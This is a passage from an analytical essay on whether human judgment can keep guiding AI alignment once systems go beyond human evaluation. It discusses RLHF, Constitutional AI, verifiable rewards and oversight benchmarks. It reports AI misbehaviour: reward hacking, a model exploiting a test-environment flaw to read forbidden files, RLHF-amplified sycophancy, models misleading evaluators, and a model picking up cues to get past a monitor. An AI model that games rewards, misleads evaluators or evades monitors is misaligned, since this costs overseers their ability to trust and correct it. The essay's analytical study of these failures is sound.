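*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that access to a pretrained model makes this program much shorter. In tests on mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, programs of a few kilobytes were enough for pretrained models to perform well. After pretraining alone, strong performance often required programs of megabytes or even gigabytes, while after post-training less than a kilobyte was enough.

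A rough calculation for InstructGPT supports the same conclusion. Four outputs can be ranked in 24 ways and nine in 362,880, so a ranking carries at most 4.6 bits of information for four outputs and 18.5 bits for nine. If the contractors ranked four to nine outputs once for each of 33,000 prompts, their rankings carried at most 19 to 76 kilobytes in total, less than a typical phone photo. A 175-billion-parameter model could not have learned grammar or history from those rankings.

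InstructGPT also generalized in a way that fits this account. More than 96% of its training prompts were in English and few involved code, yet it could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. The contractors seem to have brought out a general tendency to follow instructions, which they didn't have to teach separately for each language.

But post-training does more than choose a format. *Represented but misread* cites work by Raghavendra and colleagues, who found that models keep improving with more fine-tuning data. In its own experiments, post-training reduced the information available at the point where some models, including Gemma 3, give their answer. The hypothesis therefore held for how those models represent a text, but not for the models as a whole.

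Without human judgments, the base model would keep its abilities, but developers would need some other way to select the behavior they want. The judgments can therefore be indispensable even if they contain little information. They also helped improve one of OpenAI's baselines, an unmodified GPT-3 with text added before the user's prompt to make it follow instructions better. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for this text, and they chose the candidate that scored highest on a reward model fitted to human judgments. Contractors still preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3 with the added text 71% of the time.

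This account may be compatible with premise 2. Arthur points out that a technology can depend on more than one central effect. A laser printer, for example, needs both a laser that produces intense, highly focused light and a charged surface that attracts toner. Today's assistants may likewise depend both on the abilities a network acquires by predicting text and on people's ability to recognize the behavior they want.

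### Principles that a model applies

Developers can also write down what they want and have a model judge the outputs. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used this approach to train a model to be harmless without human labels for harmlessness.

The researchers began with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then told the model to identify what was harmful in its answer and rewrite it without the harmful content. In the rewritten answer, the model called the plan an invasion of privacy and warned of legal trouble. The researchers repeated this process several times, drawing a principle at random each time, and then trained a pretrained model on the revised answers.

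The next stage resembled RLHF, except that a model compared the answers. It received two answers and a principle, and chose the answer that fit the principle better. The researchers fitted a preference model (or reward model) to these choices and trained the assistant to score well on it. About ten principles replaced the tens of thousands of human labels usually used.

The hired evaluators preferred the new assistant to earlier ones trained on human harmlessness labels. Part of its advantage may come from a change in the standard. The earlier labelers had rewarded evasive answers, so models trained on their labels often dodged difficult questions. In the new comparison, the researchers told evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Written principles make such a change easier, because a team can edit a sentence instead of collecting new labels.

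People no longer gave the training signal for harmlessness, but they still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, wrote the principles and many of the harmful prompts, and judged the finished assistant. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and think a larger group should rework them.

The judging model also depended a good deal on people. It had learned what words like "harmful" mean from human writing. To find out whether models could judge well enough, the researchers tested them on 438 pairs of answers from which people had already picked the better one.

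Written principles have become more important since. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which explains why the company wants certain behavior instead of mainly listing rules. Claude uses the document to write training data for future versions, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback on the text, but people at the company made the final decisions about its content.

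### Programs that check answers

For some tasks, a program can judge outputs without using a model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and logic problems. For math problems, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a program checked whether it was correct. A second reward, with equal weight, went to outputs that separated the reasoning from the answer in the required format. No person ranked outputs, and there was no reward model.

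DeepSeek avoided learned reward models here because, in large-scale training, models tended to exploit the reward model's flaws, a problem known as reward hacking. A program that compares an answer with the known solution is harder to exploit.

R1-Zero kept improving throughout this training. It learned to check its own work and to try different approaches, although nobody had trained it on examples of either. These results are the best evidence that human comparisons are not essential for training a capable model.

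R1-Zero also had faults that its rewards could not detect. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), its answers were hard to read and mixed several languages. A correct answer that is half in Chinese is not quite what a user who asked in English wanted.

DeepSeek fixed this in R1, which went through more stages of training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated with newer models, lists the stages. R1 received an extra reward for keeping to one language, then more training on example answers. In the final stage, DeepSeek added rewards from models of people's preferences to make R1 more helpful and safer, and kept the program-based rewards for reasoning problems.

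If DeepSeek had removed everything based on human preferences from R1's training, the model would probably have kept most of its skill at mathematics and lost some of its helpfulness and safety. This is a problem for treating verifiable reward as the operational principle of alignment. Users want correct answers, but they and developers also care about tone, honesty, relevance and what the model refuses to do. *DeepSeek-Inspired Exploration of RL-based LLMs and Synergy with Wireless Networks* (2025) says that reward rules for particular domains are difficult to write, and that this is a major obstacle to using the method more widely.

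The InstructGPT study gives some idea of how much such rules would miss. Ouyang and colleagues found that only about 18% of their customers' prompts asked for classification or answers to questions, which are relatively easy to score automatically. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. The team also trained versions of GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, many of them chosen because a program could score them. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time. Those models learned from example answers rather than by reinforcement, so the test did not directly compare InstructGPT with R1-Zero's method. People also use models for programming much more now than in 2022, and programs can test much of that work.

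People still set the standard when rewards are verifiable. They have to pick the problems, supply the solutions or tests, and decide that passing them is what matters. They also have to notice when a model passes the tests in the wrong way. Anthropic's review of training data for the models it released in September 2026 includes a section on reward hacking and lying in its training environments.

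### What developers disclose about human comparisons

Anthropic, a leading developer, still has people compare outputs. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company hires workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The card describes post-training as aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, but does not give the number of human comparisons or their share of the training.

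European rules require developers to publish a summary of their training data, but the summary for Claude Opus 5 doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among its text and images, but does not specify how much came from people and how much from models. Developers report only the total amount of text, in very broad ranges, and Anthropic ticked the highest, more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Anthropic would have ticked the same box whether it used a million comparisons of 1,000 tokens each, which would be at most 0.01% of that total, or a hundred million, which would be at most 1%.

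The training data for Claude Opus 5 may also include chats that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Anthropic mentions user feedback as a possible source for Claude Sonnet 5.5. It does not give an amount for this feedback either. Pachocki says that at OpenAI an AI usually checks actions against a specification, but he does not say how often a person does.

More is public about how people decide whether to accept a finished model. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 for chemical and biological risks using only automated tests, without the experts and other human participants it uses for some models. It considered this enough because Sonnet 5 was not more capable than models it had already assessed. But specialists still write up their analysis of such results, other staff comment on it, and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination, according to Anthropic's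 *System Card* (2026) for the model.

These people judge evidence about the model more often than they judge its outputs. The alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied partly on an automated audit of its behavior and on monitoring of its use inside the company. An external testing partner also caught the model exploiting a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Automated tools can sort through far more outputs than people can, but people must still decide how much to trust the tools and whether the behavior they find is acceptable.

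The public record therefore supports a weak version of premise 2. Human comparisons remain part of post-training, but nobody outside the companies can tell how large a part they play.

### Narrow and broad formulations

A reward model scored the outputs during InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, so "people score outputs" does not literally describe even that system. Bai and colleagues make the same point about RLHF in general, which they call a step toward having AI supervise AI. A fair version of the narrow formulation has to include reward models fitted to human choices.

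Each of the three remaining formulations describes at least part of present practice. The table shows which methods each one fits and how it affects premise 4, the claim that the principle fails on tasks people cannot judge.

| Operational principle | Methods it fits | If people cannot judge the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| People score outputs, directly or through a model fitted to their scores | RLHF, including the training for helpfulness in Constitutional AI | The principle fails |
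| People set a standard and check that the evaluator applies it | The same, plus the training for harmlessness in Constitutional AI and R1-Zero | It depends on whether people can still check the evaluator |
| A competent judge scores outputs | All of these | The principle works if there is another competent judge |

The narrow formulation makes premise 4 easy to defend, because a reward model can't learn anything useful from people who can't tell good outputs from bad ones. But it also implies that Anthropic changed the principle for harmlessness in 2022, and that DeepSeek changed it for mathematics by 2025. Both changes applied to tasks that people can evaluate. People can judge whether an answer about a neighbor's wifi is harmful, and the math problems had known solutions.

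Anyone who accepts the narrow formulation must therefore accept that alignment has already changed its principle at least twice. These changes would count as radical by Arthur's test but look less dramatic by Vincenti's, because the designers could reuse so much. Bai and colleagues kept the preference model, the reinforcement learning and most of the rest of RLHF, and had good reason to expect the result to work. The argument's conclusion would still follow for superhuman systems, but calling the change they require "radical design" would be a weaker warning than it first sounds.

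Under the broad formulation, premise 2 is almost certainly true, but premise 4 no longer follows from premise 3, because something else might be able to judge a task that people can't. The argument would need a further premise, that no other competent judge is available.

An operational principle can specify what a component has to achieve without specifying how. The airplane's principle requires an engine to supply the forward motion but leaves open whether the engine has pistons or a turbine. The turbojet was a radically new engine, but it didn't change that principle. Likewise, "a competent judge scores outputs" is not too vague to be an operational principle just because "competent" leaves open how the judge works. A radically new kind of judge might therefore leave the principle of alignment unchanged.

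The middle formulation fits the evidence best. In every case where developers removed human comparisons, people still chose the game score, the principles or the math problems, and decided whether the result was good enough. It is also the hardest to use in the argument, because the answer under it varies from task to task. A mathematician can test a proof checker on short proofs, read its code, and then trust it with a proof too long for anyone to read. Bai and colleagues could test their judging models on 438 pairs of answers because people knew which answers were better. On a task beyond human evaluation, nobody would know which answers were better, so people would need another way to test the judging model.

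## What it means for a task to be beyond human evaluation

According to premise 3, some tasks that superhuman systems perform are beyond human evaluation. Whether a task is beyond human evaluation depends heavily on how much time and help the evaluators have. A contractor with five minutes can't tell whether a new proof in number theory is sound, but a number theorist with a year usually can. If premise 3 were only about evaluators like the contractor, it would be true but fairly harmless, because a developer could hire number theorists.

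### Four things people may be unable to do

People can fall short on a task in at least four ways, and a developer who trains models on human judgment can address three of them.

| What people cannot do | Example | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a good output | Demonstrate a backflip for a one-legged robot | Ask people to judge outputs instead |
| Judge an output unaided | Tell from one reading whether a legal brief cites real cases | Give them time, tools or expert help |
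| Judge an output even with time, tools and experts | Possibly, tell whether a much smarter system would stay honest once in use | Nothing, while training depends on people's judgments |
| Judge every output | Read all the code a company's models write in a month | Check a sample, or fit a reward model to one |

The argument that human judgment fails for superhuman systems depends on there being tasks that people cannot judge even with time, tools and expert help. RLHF already works when people can't produce the output themselves, and its reward models score more outputs than people could read. People are still the judges when they have extra time and expert help. All of these cases are what Vincenti calls normal design, under harder conditions.

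A tool counts as help here if people can check that it works, as they can test a calculator on sums they already know. If people follow an AI system's verdicts with no way to check the system, it has replaced their judgment.

The term "scalable oversight" has covered both evaluators' shortage of time and their lack of ability. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two definitions of it. The 2016 definition concerns making good use of a limited amount of human oversight, while the 2022 definition concerns supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Hiring more staff would ease the first problem but might do nothing for the second.

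### Judging is often easier than producing

Leike argued in a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, that evaluating something is easier than generating it in many fields. Spectators can see who is winning a game they could not play at that level, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. Reviewing a scientific paper takes far less time than writing one, although reviewers' verdicts are notoriously noisy.

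In arithmetic, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, because the smallest one that works is 83, the 23rd prime. Checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the multiplication is still quick, but the search may be hopeless.

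How hard it is to check a claim depends on the kind of claim. A driver who claims to have a route of under 1,000 kilometers through 50 towns can prove it by adding up the distances. Proving that no shorter route exists is much harder, because there is no comparable sum to do and there are about 3 × 10⁶² routes to rule out. Similarly, a reviewer can prove that a program contains a back door by pointing to it, but has to account for the whole program to show that it contains none. Developers of powerful systems want to be able to claim that an output has no serious hidden flaw, which is a claim of this harder kind.

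Delayed consequences cause a different problem. Two pension plans may look equally sensible today, and it may take thirty years to find out which was better, but human raters in RLHF make their comparisons within minutes. The contractors who worked on InstructGPT faced a small version of this problem when they had to guess whether a text might do harm later.

People may also lack the concepts they need to judge an output. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which 19th-century physicists thought light traveled. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. If a machine had printed out Einstein's theory in 1880, the best physicists alive might well have ranked it below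 a competent paper on the properties of the aether. An experiment would have helped them judge the theory, but more time to read it would not have helped much.

### A proof that nobody can read

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At ten seconds a line, one person working full time would need almost 24 years to read it.

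The hypothesis itself is short. It concerns the zeta function, which for some complex numbers s is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum approaches a finite value only if the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

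A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof. A fairly small program called the kernel checks each step of the proof against fixed rules of logic. If every step passes, the statement follows from the axioms, no matter who found the proof or how inelegant it is.

People still have to judge whether the statement means what they think it means. Suppose someone defined the zeta function by the infinite sum alone, and stated the hypothesis only for numbers where the sum is finite. The sum is never zero there, so the claim that every zero has a real part of 1/2 would be true only because there are no zeros. The kernel would correctly accept a proof of this, but the proof would be worthless. People also have to make sure that nobody has added an extra axiom and that the checking program works. A few experts can do all this in a short time. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026),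 the Lean community certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore beyond unaided judgment but not beyond human evaluation, because the permitted tools include a proof checker. This is possible because the hypothesis fits in a few lines and mathematicians agree on what it means.

A shorter, 76,000-line version of the proof appeared on November 25, and it also passed the computer checks that Michael Rubinstein describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At ten seconds a line, one person could read it in about five weeks. Whether people can read a system's work therefore depends partly on its form, and a developer can ask for a different form. The kernel does not measure everything one might want from a proof, such as whether it teaches mathematicians something.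 Training a model to write proofs that do would require mathematicians, or some other judge, to identify them.

### A move in Go

In the second game of its March 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a move that professional commentators at first suspected was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players now admire the move. If DeepMind had trained the program by asking professionals to compare moves, the training might have taught it to avoid this one.

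The win alone doesn't prove that the move was good, since AlphaGo might have won in spite of it. A better test would be to play many games from that position, half with the move and half with the one the professionals expected. If the unexpected move raised the chance of winning from 50% to 55%, about 1,600 games with each move would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. No human pair could play that many, but strong programs can, and people can confirm the programs are strong by checking whom they beat.

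Go moves are hard to judge by inspection but easy to judge by their consequences, because the rules determine who has won, a game is over quickly, and a bad move hurts nobody. A developer who can use the consequences to judge a move does not need people to understand it.

### Code that nobody has time to read

A large code base can be as long as the Lean proof, but it usually has no theorem to check it against. Developers can test only some of the possible inputs, since a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them. A proof checker can confirm that a program meets a complete specification, but most software doesn't have one, and the people who ordered the software would struggle to write it.

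Experts can still read any small part of what AI produces, but Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume may overwhelm human oversight long before any of it exceeds what experts can understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, says he barely looks at raw code anymore, and a colleague who posts as roon describes having little choice but to let one copy of a model read what another has written. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that it did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve something without understanding it.

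Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which the people responsible for a project have to explain it to an independent examiner without help from an AI. The examiners would choose only some of the work. If nobody understands 5% of a company's projects, then 60 random audits have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them, which is enough to expose a general decline in understanding. But if a single project out of 10,000 has a disastrous flaw, the same 60 audits have only a 0.6% chance of including it.

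On its own, volume gives the argument little support, because people can still judge each output. But a shortage of time can turn into a lack of ability. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which software developers who used AI to work with an unfamiliar programming library ended up worse at understanding the library, reading code and finding bugs. If engineers at AI companies lose skills in the same way, they may become unable to check a code base that they could once have checked with enough effort.

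### Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks

Alignment research is a more serious candidate for premise 3. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al.) follows Leike in placing research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, success is verifiable and experts agree about it. On a fuzzy task, it is hard to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree.

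A task can be fuzzy, meaning that it has no clear criteria, and still be easy for people to judge. Hardly anyone could write down exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognize buses easily. Bowkis and colleagues count writing as another such task. RLHF suits these tasks well. They worry instead about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", on which human judgment is also systematically flawed.

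They imagine a future in which AI agents do much of the research needed to decide whether the next model is safe to release. This research would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). They think producing this assessment involves at least two tasks that are beyond human evaluation.

One task that can be hard for humans to evaluate is deciding what the available measurements mean. Researchers can't put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does, so they have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, small models deliberately made to misbehave, and readings of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much these substitutes reveal about the powerful system.

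Evaluation can also fail when an assessor adds up evidence whose errors are linked. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that a new model is scheming and has ten papers, each of which alone would double the odds that it is not. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, so that together they provide no more evidence than one, the odds are 2 to 1 and the probability is 33%. An assessor who misjudges how the papers are connected can therefore get the probability wrong even if no paper contains a mistake, and the connections may be hard to see when the same agents wrote all the papers.

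Other sciences can recover from many bad judgments because later results expose the errors, as they did with the theory of the aether. Bowkis and colleagues note that this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. In alignment, the correction might come too late, because the first clear evidence that an assessment was too optimistic could be the behavior of a misaligned system already in use.

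These are good reasons to think that alignment research is hard to judge and that mistakes in it would have serious consequences, but they are weaker evidence that no amount of help would be enough. Bowkis and colleagues consider better-trained judges, better reviewing tools and structured discussion, and conclude that these will probably not be sufficient because human judgment is fundamentally limited. They offer no measurement to support this forecast, and they also say that misbehavior in current models is often easy to catch. Their suggestion that a solution for superhuman systems might rely on concepts foreign to human thought, or on patterns learned from vast amounts of data, fits premise 3 best, but nobody has yet had to evaluate such a solution.

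### How well researchers judge research proposals

Leike expects researchers to be able to check an AI's work on alignment because alignment is their own field. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected some evidence on how well researchers can do this, although they mainly aimed to test models. They took 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship program and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer what questions might have prompted them. The model then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions. One was to measure whether a model working inside a monitoring system picks up clues, such as delays, that would help it get past the monitor.

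Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. One reader of the forum post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

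Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement over all judgments was 49%, but among judgments in which a researcher had strong confidence, it rose from 59% to 68%. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the chosen answer on these pairs 77% of the time.

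The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 could barely be distinguished from chance, and the other models could not be. Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance and one scored below it, as reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*.

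Some of the models' errors have ordinary causes. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they were given the researchers' scoring guide, which included an instruction not to focus on this.

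For premise 3, the human disagreements are more informative than the models' scores. Baig and colleagues analyzed transcripts of the discussions to find their causes:

- In 32% of cases, a researcher had misread the proposal or did not know of relevant earlier work, or both researchers found the text confusing. More time and help should fix most of these.
- In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Experiments could settle some of these.
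- In 21%, they differed over how important, feasible or original a proposal was, or over how to weigh these qualities against each other.
- The remaining 24% had other causes, including unclear standards for whether a proposal answered its question.

About a third of the disagreements suggest that researchers could not judge well in the time they had, which is a problem a developer can address. Disagreements over how to weigh importance against originality are harder to interpret, because there may be no right answer for the researchers to find. If there isn't one, it is misleading to say that they can't tell good proposals from bad.

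The benchmark also measures agreement, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points wherever they were wrong. If two researchers are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, an agreement rate of 77% implies that each is right about 87% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77. A perfect judge would then score about 87%, and a model that scored 60% would clearly be a worse judge than the researchers. But if researchers share mistaken beliefs, they can agree and still be wrong, and the 77% figure puts no limit on how often they are. On a task beyond human evaluation, a benchmark made of human judgments could not distinguish a judge who is better than people from one who is worse.

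*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compares more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals, based on the literature up to the end of 2025, with the papers that the same research communities published in 2026. When experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The papers are a useful comparison because researchers had put real work into the ideas behind them. However, they still reflect what people chose to pursue, and "expected success" is a prediction by human reviewers.

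### Alignment failures with a score

In August 2026, the month *TASTE* appeared, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) described AI agents doing very well at another part of alignment research. At Anthropic, agents working as alignment researchers reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

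Each of the ten failures was measurable. If a method is meant to reduce sycophancy, researchers can measure sycophancy before and after applying it and keep the method if sycophancy falls. They can do this without being good at judging proposals, just as people can see who won a game of Go without understanding a surprising move. Verifiable rewards in training are based on the same idea.

Human judgment comes in when people choose the measure, much as it does when they check the statement of a theorem. But there is no agreed definition of sycophancy, whereas mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says. Suppose researchers measure sycophancy by telling a model that its correct answer is wrong and counting how often it changes its answer. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score, even though it would also fail to correct real errors that users pointed out.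 That flaw is easy to see, but a flaw in a measure of whether a superhuman system is honest might not be.

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls problems with an easily verified numerical result "number-go-up tasks" and argues that people can hand these over even to AIs they don't trust. People would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. The post also lists some questions that are hard to turn into a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. For alignment, this is close to the question that matters most, and success on small open models leaves it open.

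Confirmed examples of tasks that fully satisfy premise 3 are hard to find. To show that experts misjudged an output despite every available form of help, someone has to know the right answer, so there must have been another way to judge the output, even if only by waiting. The known cases are therefore ones like the aether, where the answer came later.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes for experiments. Researchers can take tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and measure how much a given form of help improves the non-experts' verdicts. They can also use finished research projects whose results are too recent for a model to have learned in training. Both methods provide known answers for comparison, so they are limited to questions that somebody was able to answer.

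## Whether the principle fails or only works less well

According to premise 4, human judgment fails on tasks that people cannot evaluate, rather than just working less well. One can test this claim using Polanyi's distinction between a machine that is out of order and one that cannot work. An evaluator who makes mistakes might be like a leaky pump, which better seals would fix, or like a suction pump over a 12-meter well, which cannot lift water that far however good its seals are. Whether evaluators are wrong about the same things, and whether anybody knows it, matters more than how often they are wrong.

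### Independent mistakes

Suppose that one of two outputs really is better, and that each person who compares them picks the wrong one with probability e, independently of everyone else. A developer collects n verdicts and goes with the majority. On average a share 1 − e of the verdicts is right, which is ½ − e above the halfway mark. The actual share varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(e(1 − e)/n). For a fixed level of confidence, the margin above one half has to equal a fixed number z of standard deviations. Solving for n gives

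n = 4z² × e(1 − e) / (1 − 2e)².

For 99% confidence, z is about 2.33, and the formula gives 3 verdicts at an error rate of 10%, 130 at 40% and 536 at 45%. The formula is only approximate when the number of verdicts is as small as it is at 10%, where the exact number is 5. By the formula, a developer needs about 43 times as many verdicts at 40% as at 10%, and about 176 times as many at 45%. At 50% the denominator is zero, and no number of verdicts is enough, because each one is as likely to be wrong as right.

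Money can solve this problem until the error rate gets very close to 50%. For one of Christiano and colleagues' video games, 176 times as many comparisons would have cost only about $6,300. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each was wrong in about 16% of comparisons, which requires only twice as many verdicts as an error rate of 10%. Even the safety researchers in *TASTE*, who at first agreed just 53% of the time, would by the same reasoning have been wrong 38% of the time and needed 28 times as many verdicts as at 10%, provided that each pair of proposals had a right answer.

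A reward model can pool verdicts on many similar pairs, so it does not need several verdicts on the same pair. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well this works in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They took correct labels for a set of science questions and flipped some at random until the labels were only as accurate as a weak model's answers. A classifier trained on the resulting labels was still substantially more accurate than the labels.

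If people are wrong more than 50% of the time, collecting more verdicts makes the majority less reliable. When each person is wrong 60% of the time, a single verdict is wrong 60% of the time, but a majority of 130 is wrong about 99% of the time. These verdicts contain as much information as those of people who are right 60% of the time, because the developer could reverse them. But someone would have to know that people are usually wrong on this task, and it is hard to see who could know that if the task is beyond human evaluation.

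### Mistakes that people share

Real evaluators do not err independently. They get tired in similar ways, have read many of the same things, and tend to trust a confident tone. Suppose that on four-fifths of comparisons 10% of evaluators are wrong, and that on the remaining fifth a confident tone misleads 70% of them. A single verdict is then wrong 22% of the time. If the developer buys hundreds of verdicts on every comparison, the majority will be right on nearly all of the first group and wrong on nearly all of the second. Paying hundreds of times as much therefore lowers the error rate only to about 20%.

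Casper and colleagues sort such problems by whether RLHF can solve them. They call careless mistakes tractable, because better working conditions and quality checks reduce them. They also consider it a tractable problem when evaluators cannot see everything relevant. In one case they cite, evaluators saw two-dimensional images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because in the images this looked the same as reaching for it. A view from another side would have shown the difference.

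"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" treats as fundamental both people's inability to judge difficult tasks and their tendency to fall for misleading outputs. Its evidence includes a study by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time.

Casper and colleagues call a problem fundamental when improvements to RLHF can reduce it but never fully remove it. RLHF can still work despite such a problem. They also count the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback as fundamental, and nobody would say that RLHF fails because good feedback is expensive. Whether the remaining errors ruin the result or only make it slightly worse depends on what happens to them in training.

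Training does not treat all outputs alike. It makes high-scoring outputs more likely, including those that score well because people misjudge them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics for models that endorse a user's false beliefs. With the reward r and penalty constant β used to train InstructGPT, the best possible model gives each output a probability proportional to

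π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is again the starting model. Suppose this model endorses a false belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the other 80%. If people pick the endorsing answer in 55% of comparisons, the reward model will score it 0.2 points higher. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by e², or about 7.4, and the share of endorsing answers rises from 20% to 65%. If people instead pick the correcting answer 55% of the time, the share falls to about 3%. Optimization turns a slight preference into a strong one, so it makes an enormous difference which side of 50% people are on.

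Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, a behavior becomes more common exactly when it correlates with high reward (in the exponential form above) among the starting model's answers. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, training has little agreement to amplify. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher than correction, and this changed behavior in every configuration they tried.

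They also derive a penalty for agreement, which is subtracted from the reward. This is the smallest correction that keeps training from increasing sycophancy, and it leaves the rest of RLHF unchanged. So a developer may still be able to repair an error that all evaluators share. But this requires someone to recognize which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them.

Developers have had to deal with this in practice. Lambert describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. When a user reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured a milder version. In its tests, RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace setting, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with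 statements that are literally true. Both are failures of RLHF, but people who read the outputs with some care could see what was wrong, so neither is the kind of failure premise 4 requires.

### A disputed experiment on misled evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes models better at a task or only better at convincing people. They chose tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program that the researchers could check with tests.

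Thirty-five people experienced in reading and answering questions judged the answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students who knew the programming language judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

The reading model was trained with one of two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other imitated the preferences people expressed on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied mostly on simple tests.

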